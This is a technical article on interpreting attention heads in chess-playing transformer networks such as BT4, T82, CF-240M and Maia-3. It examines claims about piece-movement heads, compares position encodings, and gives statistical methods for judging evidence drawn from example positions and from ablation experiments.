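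Even BT4 did not learn piece geometry entirely from scratch. Its developers designed its position encoding around the idea that squares a knight's, rook's or bishop's move apart are close neighbours. Its training targets also contain piece geometry, because they are chess moves. When the target is a knight move, training raises the score of a pair of squares a knight's move apart.

### What the training comparisons show

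Two papers by overlapping teams compare encodings by training small networks that are otherwise nearly identical. The first two columns of percentages below show policy accuracy, or how often the network's preferred move matches its training target. The last column shows the percentage of human moves the network matched.

| Encoding | Policy accuracy, Monroe and Chalmers | Policy accuracy, Monroe and colleagues | Elo of the same networks | Human moves matched, Maia-3 |
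|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 57.44% | 56.6% | 0 | 54.7% |
| Relative bias | 58.23% | 57.5% | 40 | 54.6% |
| Shaw and colleagues | 59.27% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GAB | not tested | 58.5% | 83 | 55.4% |

Monroe and Chalmers found that replacing absolute embeddings with the Shaw scheme raised policy accuracy by 1.83 points in networks of about 6 million parameters. They had observed that doubling the size of such a network adds about 1.5 points, so the better encoding improved accuracy more than doubling the network's size would.

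The Elo values come from a tournament among networks of about 4 million parameters, with 200 games between each pair. Monroe and colleagues set the absolute network to 0 and give a margin of 18 points either way for each value, so the three intervals don't overlap. The GAB network had 9% more parameters than the other two, which might explain some of its lead. However, a smaller GAB network scored −4, about level with the absolute network, despite having about a third fewer parameters.

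In Maia-3, at the 5-million-parameter scale, relative biases gave no gain over absolute embeddings (54.6% against 54.7%, each with a margin of 0.1), while GAB added 0.7 points to the absolute result. The relative-bias result is hard to explain if networks improve simply because the encoding makes piece moves easy to represent. A relative table reduces a knight's move to eight entries whether the training target is a Leela search or a human choice, but it helped only with the Leela target. Monroe and colleagues found that good encodings matter more for predicting strong players than weak ones. The mix of ratings in the human data may therefore hide some of the benefit, but they don't test this explanation for the relative biases.

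Neither paper compares GAB directly with the Shaw scheme. The 59.27% and 58.5% come from different training runs, so comparing them doesn't show which is better. Monroe and Chalmers say the network that generated their self-play data had a "slightly weaker position encoding" than their own. Monroe and colleagues say that what appears to be the same network, with about 100 million parameters and 600 search nodes per move, used GAB. The Shaw scheme may therefore be a little stronger. GAB's practical advantage is that it only adds a number to each logit, so it can run on existing memory-efficient attention code.

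Together, the comparisons are good evidence that chess transformers play better when their attention can express the geometry of the board, and that GAB's ability to adapt to the position probably helps further. They are much weaker evidence about individual heads. Each comparison changes the encoding in every head and trains a new network, so it measures the gain for the whole network. Some of that gain may come from geometry unrelated to how pieces move, such as the squares around a castled king. With GAB, some may come simply from giving every head access to a summary of the board.

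Litman's *fork around and find out part 2* describes a Maia-3 head whose GAB pattern is almost exactly a knight's move. We can't tell from the 0.7-point gain from GAB whether that head helps choose knight moves, because the training comparison never changes that head alone.

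## What researchers saw when they inspected the maps

Researchers studied individual heads by drawing their attention maps and looking at them. In 2024, researchers used this method to describe T82, BT4 and CF-240M. All three descriptions include piece-movement heads, but they differ on how common such heads are.

### How many heads follow a piece

Jenner and colleagues give the only count of piece-movement heads. They inspected T82's attention maps by hand in random positions and listed 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. These 78 heads are 22% of the model's 360 and are spread fairly evenly over its 15 layers, about five in each. The researchers don't say how many positions they inspected.

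Their figure shows a few randomly chosen heads from this list, each on several random puzzles with one random query square per puzzle. It gives a fair idea of what they meant by a piece-movement head, but it shows none of the other 282 heads for comparison. The positions are also unusual. The set includes only puzzles that T82 solves and a much smaller network does not. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often to take a sacrificed piece.

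In the Lc0 post on BT4, Monroe writes that the majority of heads correspond to the moves of a specific piece, and lists rooks, bishops, knights, pawns and kings. The accompanying figure shows maps from four of the 480 heads, two in layer 4 and one each in layers 5 and 13. Monroe and Chalmers also say this of "the majority" of heads in their own models, listing bishops, knights, rooks and kings. Their four examples, all from CF-240M, are heads 14 and 28 in layer 1, head 24 in layer 5 and head 22 in layer 15. Neither source gives a count or explains how the examples were chosen. Because Monroe wrote the post and co-wrote the paper, the paper's claim adds less support to the post's than it would if it came from a separate team.

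A majority of 480 heads is at least 241, which is hard to reconcile with 78 of 360. Jenner and colleagues counted no king or pawn heads, which explains some of the gap. But T82 would need at least 103 more piece-movement heads to reach a majority, which is more than all its knight, bishop and rook heads combined. If king and pawn heads were each as common as the average of the other three types, the total would be 130, or 36%.

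The networks may also really differ. T82 has fewer heads per layer than the other two, their position encodings differ, and only T82 is known to receive a table of possible moves.

The biggest obstacle is that none of these sources specifies how closely a map must resemble a piece's moves to count. In the earlier knight example around d4, a logit gap of 1 put 28% of the weight on the knight squares and a gap of 3 put 74% there. A lenient observer would accept both heads, but a strict one might accept only the second. Jenner and colleagues needed their list for an experiment on specific heads, which may have made them stricter than someone describing a general impression.

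A numerical threshold would help, but it would have to depend on the piece. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the board gives 22% of it to rook squares, averaged over all query squares, but only 8% to knight squares. Requiring half the weight to fall on a piece's squares would therefore be a much weaker test for rook heads than for knight heads.

Lin and colleagues split BT4's attention layers into many simple trained units, called Lorsa features, and wrote a criterion for when some of them should be active. One feature in layer 5 should be active on squares the player's own knight can reach. In their sample, every square where it was active met the criterion (100% precision), and it was active on 61% of the squares that did (61% recall). A bishop feature in layer 7 had 86% precision and 66% recall. These numbers don't show how many of BT4's heads follow a piece, because a Lorsa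 feature is not a head. But another researcher could repeat the check and get a different answer, which isn't possible with a claim about "the majority".

### Other patterns

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead*, the draft post about T82, gives a reason to expect some heads to attend along piece moves. If the network has computed something about a bishop on one square, such as an attack or a sacrifice, the result is likely to matter on the squares the bishop can reach. Other heads have patterns that don't match any piece's moves.

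| Where the attention goes | Example | What the network needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Squares one piece's move away | CF-240M, layer 1 head 14 | Where the two squares are |
| Squares of the query square's colour | CF-240M, layer 2 head 29 | Where the two squares are |
| The opponent's queen | CF-240M, layer 1 head 3 | What stands on the key square |
| All the opponent's pieces, about equally | CF-240M, layer 15 head 14 | What stands on the key square |
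| Pieces that can move to the query square | CF-240M, layer 11 head 2 | Both of these, and often the squares in between |

Monroe and Chalmers suggest that the same-colour head may provide information about how freely bishops can move. This is plausible, since a bishop never leaves the colour it starts on, and on an empty board it can reach any square of that colour in at most two moves. But they found the pattern by inspecting the maps and didn't test what it is for.

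When the opponent has no queen, the queen head's attention has to go elsewhere, and its map doesn't show where. A few positions after a queen trade would show whether the head spreads its attention evenly or shifts it to another piece, such as a rook. If it shifted to the rook, "most valuable enemy piece" would be a better label.

Monroe and Chalmers propose that the head that attends to all enemy pieces estimates the difference in material or the stage of the game. Equal attention weights produce an average of the pieces' value vectors, which doesn't directly contain the number of pieces. The network could still recover that number from the king's share of the average, because each side has exactly one king. The share is a sixteenth with 16 enemy pieces and a fifth with five.

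The researchers also noticed that squares in CF-240M rarely attend to themselves, although tokens in language models commonly do. The piece-movement patterns may partly explain this, since no piece can move to the square it is already on.

### Finding the pieces that can reach a square

A knight pattern around d4 can look the same whether its squares are empty or occupied. A head that finds the pieces able to move to d4 has to combine that geometry with the identity of each piece, so that it includes a knight on f5 but not a bishop there.

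Rooks, bishops and queens also need a clear path. A rook on d8 can reach d4 only if d5, d6 and d7 are empty. The dot product compares only the tokens for d4 and d8, and in a plain square-token network neither token initially contains information about the squares between them. Earlier layers must bring that information to one of the two tokens before a head can use it.

Consistent with this, Monroe and Chalmers saw heads of this kind in their models at every size, but always in the second half of the layers. They take this as a sign that the heads rely on information about piece movement gathered earlier. The two examples from BT4, in layers 10 and 13, are also in the second half.

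The explanation is stronger for some pieces than for others. Nothing can block a knight, so a head that looked only for knights able to reach a square would need only the piece's type and displacement, which CF-240M's position encoding can combine in the first layer. If blocked lines are the reason for the late appearance, these knight-only heads could appear in early layers. BT4 is less clear because its input stage and GAB both give early layers some access to the whole board.

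A head's depth alone is a poor guide to how complicated it is. For example, the head that attends to all enemy pieces is in CF-240M's last layer, even though the input already includes their positions.

### The knight on d4

Lc0 describes a case where one of these heads appears to go wrong. Head 4 in layer 10 of BT4 seems to find the opponent's pieces that can move to the query square. With f6 as the query square, it also attends to a black knight on d4, which can't get there. The squares are two files and two ranks apart, which is a bishop's move.

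Lc0's developers think the head uses a shortcut with two conditions. The key square must be a knight's, bishop's or rook's move from the query square, and the query square's token must already include the information that a piece of the type on the key square can move there. In this position another black knight and a black bishop can reach f6, so the token for f6 would contain something like "a black knight and a black bishop can come here", but not which squares they would come from.

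On an empty board, 33 squares are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move from f6. Under this shortcut, the head would give weight to any black knight or bishop on those squares, even if that piece couldn't make the move that connects its square to f6. The knight on d4 would therefore get weight, although d4 is a bishop's move from f6.

The same reasoning predicts what the head should do with other pieces. Suppose, as in Lc0's position, that a black knight and a black bishop can reach f6 but no black rook can.

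| Black piece | Can it move to f6? | Would the shortcut select it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knight on g8 | Yes | Yes |
| Knight on d4 | No | Yes, because d4 is on a diagonal from f6 |
| Bishop on f5 | No | Yes, because f5 is on the same file as f6 |
| Knight on c4 | No | No, because c4 is not on any of the 33 squares |
| Rook on f8, with a pawn on f7 | No | No, because no rook can reach f6 |

Editing the position would test the idea. One edit is to remove the knight that can reach f6 and leave the one on d4. The token for f6 should then no longer list a knight, and the weight on d4 should fall. A fall would be good evidence, because softmax normally raises the weight on the remaining squares when one square loses weight. If d4 kept its weight, the head might simply attend to any black piece on a line or a knight's move from f6. A second edit is to move the d4 knight one square to c4, where this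 shortcut predicts little attention.

A more direct test would leave every piece in place and change only the token for f6. The experimenter would run the network on the position without the real knight, save the vector for f6 just before layer 10, and insert it into the run on the original position. The experimenter would also hold GAB fixed, since it is computed from all 64 tokens. The token for d4 would not change, so a drop in its attention logit would have to come from the information at f6.

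Any of these tests would have to cover many positions, and Lc0's developers report only one. They say the shortcut may work most of the time, but that is also a guess, because no one has counted how often it fails.

The attention to d4 may not be a mistake. It is one only if the head's function is to find pieces that can move to f6, and that description came from looking at its maps. The head might do something slightly different, for which the knight on d4 is relevant. BT4's policy can't settle the question, because it covers only the moves of the player whose turn it is, and the knight belongs to the opponent.

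### Does attention fall with distance?

According to Lc0, BT4's attention weights tend to fall with distance from the query square across the squares in a pattern. Monroe and Chalmers write that proximity seems to have little effect in CF-240M, though neither source gives measurements.

The two statements may both be true because they compare different squares. For example, a rook head with d4 as the query square might give 10% of its weight to d5, 4% to d8 and almost nothing to e5. Among the squares a rook can reach, weight would fall with distance, which matches Lc0's description. But d8, four squares away, would get far more weight than e5, which touches d4, so distance would be a poor guide to the map as a whole.

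The networks may also differ, since BT4 uses GAB and CF-240M uses learned position vectors. Both methods can produce weights that decrease along a line and weights that stay level.

Knight heads can't show whether attention weakens with distance, because all eight of a knight's squares are equally far away. King heads can't either, because by definition they attend to neighbouring squares. Rook and bishop heads could provide useful evidence, but the effect of distance would have to be separated from that of obstruction. A piece on d6 can block the way from d4 to d8 but never the way to d5. If a head gave less weight to squares behind a piece, its average weights would fall with distance even if distance had no effect. Comparing only open lines would remove this problem.

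### Inspections from 2025 and 2026

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) returns to T82 to study how many moves ahead it processes, and reuses the existing head labels. Its chart of important heads marks some with K, B and R, which the caption defines as king, bishop and rook heads identified by Jenner and colleagues. They listed no king heads, so the K almost certainly stands for knight. The error doesn't affect Cruz's measurements, but a reader who took the caption literally would look for the wrong pattern on the board.

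Monroe and colleagues found that the GAB map of one Leela-CF head changes to king moves late in the game. The label an observer gives that head therefore depends on which positions they happened to see, which is a problem for any list made by eye. The paper's appendix has more maps, from layer 3 of Leela-CF and layer 4 of Maia-3, but their captions give only the layer and the part of attention, not a piece.

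Litman's *Fork Around and Find Out Part 1* (2026) examines one layer of the 5M Maia-3, set to a rating of 2700, in one position. Knight forks first tend to score highly at this layer when the policy head reads the unfinished residual stream. In the position, a black knight on e4 can move to f2 and attack the white queen on d3 and the king on h1. In head 5, one of the layer's eight heads, the knight's square gives 23.8% of its attention to f2, about 15 times an even share. The other heads give that pair of squares far less.

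The GAB part of head 5 has the shape of a knight's move. Between f2 and the two attacked pieces, GAB contributes logits of 3.0 and 3.4, compared with 0.6 and 1.4 from the dot product. Litman concludes that geometry dominates here, which is reasonable given the shape of the GAB map. The size of the logits wouldn't be enough evidence by itself, since a GAB logit of 3 on every square would have no effect. The example was chosen because its best move is a knight move, so it can't show whether the head responds to forks or to knights in general.

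For the 23M Maia-3, Litman chose the heads differently, first removing each of the network's 128 heads in turn to find which mattered most to fork moves at different ratings. Litman then drew atlases of three of them, using one randomly generated position from self-play. L2H8 seems to attend to valuable pieces that stand diagonally near each other. L5H2 follows the knight's move precisely, and its strongest weights run from a valuable piece's square to squares where a knight would fork that piece and another. L7H12 looks similar but more diffuse, and Litman finds parts of it hard to explain.

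This order of work guarantees that the heads matter to something, unlike a search for attractive patterns. But the three heads can't be used to estimate how common knight patterns are, because Litman selected them for their effect on forks. The description of L5H2, "squares where a knight would fork two pieces", goes beyond geometry. It is a claim about how the head responds to the pieces, and it would need to be tested on positions with and without such forks.

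So far, researchers have mainly gained useful names for heads and useful guesses about what they do from inspecting the maps. Once Jenner and colleagues had a list of knight, bishop and rook heads, they knew which attention entries to remove to test whether T82 uses those heads to work out the consequences of later moves. The knight shape in the 5M Maia-3 gave Litman a specific head to investigate. The appendix to *Fork around and find out part 3* also mentions a GAB pattern that looks just like a bishop's moves but is unrelated to where in the network bishop moves begin to score highly.

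## What a few example positions can and cannot establish

To check a label such as "knight head" on many positions, researchers need a number. A simple one is the share of a row's weight that falls on squares a knight's move from the query square. If $N(i)$ is the set of those squares for query square $i$, the knight share is

$$S_i=\sum_{j\in N(i)}\alpha_{ij}$$

If a head spread its attention evenly over the board, its knight share would be the number of squares in $N(i)$ divided by 64, which is 12.5% from d4 and 3.1% from a1. Averaging this share over all 64 query squares gives the chance rate for a whole atlas. Other pieces have their own chance rates, which are calculated here for a piece on an otherwise empty board.

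| Piece | Ordered pairs of squares one move apart | Share of all 4,096 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 336 | 8.2% |
| King | 420 | 10.3% |
| Bishop | 560 | 13.7% |
| Rook | 896 | 21.9% |

Language-model researchers already use a measure of this kind. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting attention heads and uses it to find induction heads, which attend from the current token to whatever followed an earlier copy of it. The induction score is a head's average attention on such pairs of tokens. It misses looser versions of the same behaviour, such as a head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", apparently because the words rhyme. A knight share would have similar gaps. A head that attends only to enemy knights able to reach the query square would score low in most rows, because most squares have no such knight.

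### One row, worked through

From b1, a knight can reach a3, c3 and d2. Suppose a head's row for b1 puts 24% of its weight on c3, 12% on a3, 6% on d2 and 30% on e8, and spreads the remaining 28% over the other 60 squares. The row's knight share is then 42%. Uniform attention would give 3/64, or 4.7%, so the share is about nine times chance, even though e8 gets more weight than any other square.

The same 42% would be much less impressive from d4, where it is only 3.4 times chance. To compare rows fairly, we can convert each share into the logit gap that would produce it if all $k$ knight squares had one logit and all other squares another:

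$$g=\ln\left(\frac{S_i}{1-S_i}\times\frac{64-k}{k}\right)$$

This conversion gives a gap of 2.7 for the b1 row and 1.6 for a share of 42% from d4. It also removes the apparent blurring in the corner, because shares of 74% from d4 and 39% from a1 both convert to a gap of 3.

The chance rate of 8.2% is a suitable baseline only if a head without knight geometry treats all key squares alike, and many heads don't. For example, a head might always put all its weight on the enemy queen. If the queen is on f5, the knight share is 100% in the eight rows a knight's move away and 0 in the other 56, for an average of 12.5%. With the queen on h8, the average would be 3.1%. A better baseline is the knight share the head would have if every query square used the average of the head's 64 rows. For the queen head, this baseline equals the measured share, so the comparison gives no evidence of knight geometry.

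The moves of different pieces also overlap. A head that attends evenly to the eight squares around d4 has a king share of 100%, but its rook and bishop shares are 50% each, which is about two and a half times chance for a bishop on d4. Researchers should therefore report the shares for all the pieces, or leave adjacent squares out of the rook and bishop counts. Knight squares don't have this problem, since no other piece can make a knight's move.

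None of the teams that described piece-movement heads in T82, BT4 and CF-240M reported such shares. The precision and recall that Lin and colleagues give for Lorsa features come closest. Computing the shares for every head in all three networks would probably settle much of the disagreement over how common these heads are.

### How many positions are enough?

A researcher also has to decide in advance what counts as an exception. For example, a position might count as one if the head's average knight share there is below 40%. If the true exception rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no exceptions in $n$ independent positions is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

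$$p_u=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has had a particular side effect.

| Positions without an exception | 95% upper limit on the exception rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Five examples that all show the pattern are therefore compatible with a head that lacks it in four positions out of ten. But they are good evidence that the pattern isn't rare. If it appeared in only one position in five, the chance of seeing it five times in a row would be about 0.03%.

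A single position can show that a head is able to produce a knight pattern, or disprove a claim that it always does. Monroe and Chalmers write that one CF-240M head "always attends to the opponent's queen". No sample of positions could prove that, but one position where the head ignores the opponent's queen would disprove it.

The 64 boards in an atlas all come from one position, so they show in detail how the pattern changes with the query square but almost nothing about how it changes with the pieces. Litman drew the atlases of three Maia-3 heads on one randomly generated position, so for exceptions that depend on the position, the sample size is 1. In the caption for L2H8, Litman adds that the head "varies little by position". That claim would have to rest on other positions, and Litman doesn't say how many.

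The limit also applies only to positions like those in the sample. Luger and colleagues found an exception that ordinary examples had missed. The language model Claude Haiku 3.5 splits a year such as 1776 into two tokens, 1 and 776. One head that handles years attends from the second token to the first, and the examples suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried different years in a fixed sentence, they found strong attention only up to 1986.

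That leaves 13 exceptions in 1,000 years. Someone who tested five years chosen at random would miss them all 94% of the time, and would have to test 229 for a 95% chance of catching one. Checking the years in order finds the exceptions easily because they are all at one end. Exceptions in chess heads may well cluster too, for instance in endgames or in positions without queens. If so, a sample chosen to cover different kinds of positions can find more exceptions than a larger sample of similar ones.

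### Positions from the same game

The formula assumes independent positions, but positions from one game are far from independent. Neighbouring positions differ by one move, and in networks that also receive the seven earlier boards, they share seven of their eight input boards. If a head shows a knight pattern after move 20, it will probably show one after move 21.

Medical and educational researchers face the same problem when they sample patients from the same clinic or students from the same class. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, called the design effect. With $m$ observations per group and a correlation of $\rho$ between observations in the same group, it is

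$$DE=1+\rho\,(m-1)$$

Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations. Suppose a researcher takes 30 positions from each of ten games and finds no exceptions. If $\rho$ is 0, the 300 positions give an upper limit of 1% on the exception rate. If $\rho$ is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 77 independent positions, and the limit is about 4%. At 0.5, they are equivalent to 19, and the limit is 14%. At 1, each game counts as one position, and the limit is 26%. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* also describes this extreme case, noting that if everyone in a group is identical, measuring a second person adds no information.

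The right value of $\rho$ for a chess head is unknown, and the researcher can't estimate it from a sample without exceptions because every observation is the same. The researcher could estimate it from the knight shares, which vary, but taking one position from each game is simpler.

### Choosing the clearest board

Selection can do more damage than a small sample. Suppose every head in T82 placed its three brightest squares at random. For a query square with eight knight moves, the chance that all three would land on knight squares is

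$$\frac{8\times7\times6}{64\times63\times62}\approx\frac{1}{744}$$

Adding up the chances for all 64 query squares and 360 heads gives about 11 boards per position. Someone who went through ten positions would find more than a hundred such boards, enough to fill a figure with knight patterns even if the network had learned none. Real attention isn't random, so this doesn't estimate how many published patterns are accidents, but it does show that one striking board is weak evidence when there were thousands to choose from.

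Selecting the clearest positions can also hide a real head's exceptions. Suppose a head shows a knight pattern in half of all positions. Five random positions would all show it only 3% of the time. But if someone looks at 20 positions and prints the five clearest maps, all five will show it 99.4% of the time. Five clean examples then no longer support an upper limit of 45% on the exception rate, because this method would almost always produce them even though the true rate is 50%.

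The remedy is to choose heads on one set of positions and measure them on another. Jenner and colleagues partly address the problem: they selected heads by eye, but their figure shows those heads on random positions rather than the best ones. Monroe and colleagues took a similar approach to the features of a transcoder, a trained replacement for a network's MLPs. They annotated the first 20 features in each of two layers, whatever they looked like, and marked several as not interpretable.

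### Three explanations for one picture

Even a large, unselected sample may not show what rule a head follows. Suppose a white knight stands on d4 and a black knight on f5, and the row for d4 gives f5 a lot of weight. The head might attend to every square a knight's move away, whatever is on the board (a fixed offset). It might attend to squares that the piece on d4 can move to (a legal move). Or it might attend to pieces that can move to d4.

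Monroe and Chalmers report that the piece-movement heads in CF-240M keep their patterns even when that piece is no longer on the board. If so, these heads follow fixed offsets, because the other two rules would select nothing without the piece. But Monroe and Chalmers describe another head, head 2 in layer 11, as attending to pieces that can move to the query square.

Jenner and colleagues' figure for T82 suggests the first rule, although they say that the patterns "closely resemble legal moves", which sounds like the second. They chose the figure's query squares at random, and at most four of the 64 squares normally hold a knight, so most of the knight maps probably come from squares without one. They also found similar patterns when they fixed the key square and varied the query square. If a head followed only the moves of real knights, a map made this way would be bright only at squares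 where knights stand.

Small edits to a position can distinguish the three rules. The table below shows what each rule predicts for the weight from the query square d4 to a target square. In the rook position, there is a white rook on d4, a black rook on d8 and nothing between them, and the target is d8. In the knight position, there is a white knight on d4 and a black knight on f5, and the target is f5.

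| Edit | Fixed offset | Legal move from d4 | Piece able to come to d4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the white rook from d4 | Stays | Falls | Stays |
| Add a black pawn on d6 | Stays | Falls | Falls |
| Replace the rook on d8 with a black knight | Stays | Stays | Falls |
| Remove the white knight from d4 | Stays | Falls | Stays |
| Add a black pawn on e4 | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Replace the knight on f5 with a black bishop | Stays | Stays | Falls |

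The pawn on d6 blocks the rook in both directions, so it distinguishes a fixed offset from both other rules at once. The pawn on e4 can't do this for a knight head, because knights jump over pieces. To make the distinction there, a researcher has to change the piece on one of the two squares.

Blockers are also the only way to test a fourth rule for rooks and bishops. A head might attend to the squares that a hypothetical rook on d4 could reach, stopping at the first piece in each direction. As with a fixed offset, removing the real rook would change nothing, but the pawn on d6 would block attention to d8. For a knight, this rule and the fixed offset select the same squares in every position, except for squares occupied by the player's own pieces. A clean knight map is therefore weaker evidence that a head has computed anything about the position than a rook map that stops at blockers.

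Pinning a knight takes away its legal moves without changing the knight or its target squares. With White's king on d1, the knight on d4 and a black rook on d8, the knight can't legally move. If the knight pattern stays, the head doesn't follow legal moves in the strict sense, though it might still follow how the piece on d4 moves.

These edits have side effects. The weights in a row sum to 1, so when one square gains, others lose, even if their own logits are unchanged. Comparing two squares in the same row avoids this, because

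$$\ln\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\alpha_{ik}}=e_{ij}-e_{ik}$$

and the other 62 squares drop out. For the knight position, $j$ could be f5 and $k$ could be b3, another knight square that the edits leave alone. GAB is harder to deal with, because any edit can change it. Here the useless pawn on e4 becomes useful as a control. It shows how much the ratio moves when an edit has no bearing on any of the rules. The earlier boards in the input need attention too, and the simplest solution is to fill the history with copies of the current board both before and after the edit.

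Litman used edits like these to find out which part of a fork affected the 23M Maia-3. To remove the check but keep the attack on the queen, Litman moved the enemy king to the nearest square where nothing attacked it. The king had to stay on the board because every edited position had to be legal. The same restriction applies to tests of attention maps.

Luger and colleagues show both the value and the limits of such tests. One head in their language model attended between places in a pattern they couldn't explain from ordinary text. They guessed that it attended to the odd one out, and wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other. Yet when they went back to ordinary text, many examples still didn't clearly fit their guess.

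In one of those examples, the word "Ivory", from Ivory Coast, attended strongly to the word "a" in a passage about Zambia. When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the attention dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia into the token for "a", which a reader could not have guessed from the word itself. Similarly, by the middle layers of a chess network, the token for an empty square may contain information about pieces elsewhere, so strong attention to that square does not necessarily mean the head is responding only to geometry.

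For another head, Luger and colleagues admit that they have only a small sample in which "everything so far matches the same loose template". Piece labels are more precise, since anyone can check whether f5 is a knight's move from d4. But a label can describe the attention map precisely while describing the head's rule only vaguely, which is easy to miss. BT4's attention to a knight that couldn't reach f6 may be an exception to such a label, and in *Fork around and find out part 3*, Litman had to relabel a knight-patterned head after testing it on other kinds of moves.

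### Correlations over 30,000 positions

The largest published measurement of these maps is the set of correlations that Monroe and colleagues calculated for the two parts of Maia-3's attention. If $\mathbf{r}^h_{i,p}$ is the row for head $h$, query square $i$ and position $p$, taken from one of the two parts, the averages are

$$\text{between positions}=\text{mean of }\operatorname{corr}\left(\mathbf{r}^h_{i,p},\,\mathbf{r}^h_{i,q}\right)$$

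$$\text{within a position}=\text{mean of }\operatorname{corr}\left(\mathbf{r}^h_{i,p},\,\mathbf{r}^h_{j,p}\right)$$

Both average over all heads. The table sets the results beside what some imaginary heads would produce.

| Source of the rows | Between positions | Within a position |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, GAB | 0.770 | 0.005 |
| Maia-3, dot product | 0.230 | 0.816 |
| A fixed knight pattern | 1 | About 0 |
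| A fixed rook pattern | 1 | About 0 |
| A fixed random table | 1 | About 0 |
| All weight on the enemy queen | 1 if the queen is on the same square, otherwise about 0 | 1 |

GAB behaves much like a fixed table, and the dot product more like the queen head. Monroe and colleagues conclude that GAB mainly contributes geometry specific to each square, while the dot product contributes information about the position as a whole.

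The two correlations support "specific to each square" better than "geometry", because they don't depend on the order in which the 64 squares are listed. If we shuffle the key squares of a perfect knight table, using the same shuffle for every row and position, the knight pattern disappears but both correlations stay exactly the same. Researchers therefore can't use the correlations to distinguish a knight pattern from a rook pattern, or either from a stable but meaningless table. To identify a piece, they need the maps themselves or a measure such as the knight share.

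The correlations also don't measure strength. Two rows with the same shape have a correlation of 1 even if one has a logit gap of 0.1 and the other a gap of 5, so a stable pattern could be too weak to affect the final map. Monroe and colleagues compare each part only with itself and give no number for the two combined, although an atlas usually shows the combination.

Averaging over heads hides differences between them. A mean correlation of 0.770 could come from heads that are all near 0.770, or from a large group near 1 and a smaller group near 0. In the first case, most GAB maps would be fairly reliable guides to other positions. In the second, most would be excellent guides but some would be useless, and a reader with one map couldn't tell which kind it was. Publishing the correlation for each head would help readers tell how far to trust each map.

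Still, the averages help show how far to trust an example. The square of a correlation is the fraction of the variation in one row that the other can predict. On average, a row from one position predicts at least 59% of the variation in the same row from another position for GAB, but the minimum for the dot product is only 5%. One position can therefore be a reasonable introduction to a head's GAB map, but a dot-product map needs many positions.

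### When the pattern itself changes

Monroe and Chalmers describe CF-240M's piece-movement maps as "fairly static across positions". They don't report a measurement or say how many positions they examined, but the claim fits the network's position encoding, part of which gives each pair of squares a score that doesn't change from one position to another.

In Leela-CF, the GAB map of head L14H11, in the last layer, changes from many kinds of piece moves to king moves late in the game. This doesn't contradict the claim about CF-240M, which is a different network with a different position encoding. But stability in one network doesn't guarantee stability in another.

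The two published maps, one early and one late, show that this head's pattern can change. They don't show how many other heads do the same, or what causes the change. Late positions have fewer pieces, often no queens, and kings closer to the centre, and any of these could be responsible. A researcher could remove only the queens from a middlegame position and see whether the head's attention shifts towards king moves. Plotting the share of attention that matches king moves against the number of pieces, over many games, would show whether the change is gradual or sudden.

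The head may also be shortening its range rather than switching to a different piece. A king moves like a queen limited to one square, so if the early map contains rook and bishop moves of every length, reducing the weight on distant squares would leave something that looks like a king pattern. "King head" would then be a misleading name. If the early map also includes knight squares, their weight would have to fall too. Measuring the weight separately for squares one, two, three and more steps away along each line would show whether the range shrinks gradually or the long moves disappear together.

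Random sampling can miss a change like this. If a fifth of all positions are endgames, a random sample of five will include no endgames a third of the time, and a reader would then call L14H11 a head for many kinds of moves. Sampling each stage of the game separately is better. If a hundred independent positions from each stage showed no exceptions, they would put an upper bound of 3% on the exception rate in each stage, whereas 300 positions drawn mostly from middlegames could leave the endgame almost untested.

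Maia-3 also takes the players' ratings as input, so rating is another condition to vary. Litman found that removing L5H2 or L7H12 has four to eight times as much effect on the scores of knight forks at a rating of 2500 as at 700, while the effect of removing L2H8 stays roughly constant. The learned weights don't change with the rating, and the attention maps may not either, since a head can attend to the same squares and pass on different information. Litman drew all three atlases at 2400, so they can't show whether the knight pattern in L5H2 is already present at 700.

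## What happens when attention entries are removed

An attention map shows where a head takes information from, but the rest of the network may make little use of that information. To test how much it matters, researchers change something inside the network and measure how its policy responds. Jenner and colleagues did this in T82 using ablation and activation patching.

### Two ways to intervene

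To ablate a single attention entry, the experimenter sets one weight $\alpha_{ij}$ to zero after the softmax and lets the rest of the network run as usual. If the other weights in the row stay as they were, the head's output for query square $i$ becomes

$$\mathbf{z}'_i=\mathbf{z}_i-\alpha_{ij}\,(\mathbf{x}_jW^V)$$

Square $i$ then receives nothing from square $j$ through this head. It may still receive the same information through another head or a third square, so the ablation tests the effect of removing one route, not of removing the information.

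Activation patching uses two positions, a "clean" one and a "corrupted" one with a small change that spoils the best move. The experimenter runs the network on the corrupted position and saves one activation, such as the vector for h4 after layer 10. They then run it on the clean position, replacing the original vector with the saved one. If the best move becomes less likely, the original vector held information that the move depended on and that differs between the positions. Unlike ablation, which removes everything an entry contributes, patching removes only this difference.

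Jenner and colleagues measured both kinds of effect in log odds. For a move with probability $p$, the log odds are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A fall of 1.5 in a move's log-odds divides its odds by about 4.5. This lowers a move's probability from 50% to 18%, but a move that started at 90% would still have 67% and remain the network's first choice.

### The puzzles and the future square

For their experiments, Jenner and colleagues needed positions in which the network probably has to look ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with only one move that keeps the player's advantage. They kept the puzzles that T82 solves but a very small Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, does not. They also required the small network to assign a fairly high probability to the opponent's reply, so that there was one clear line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%.

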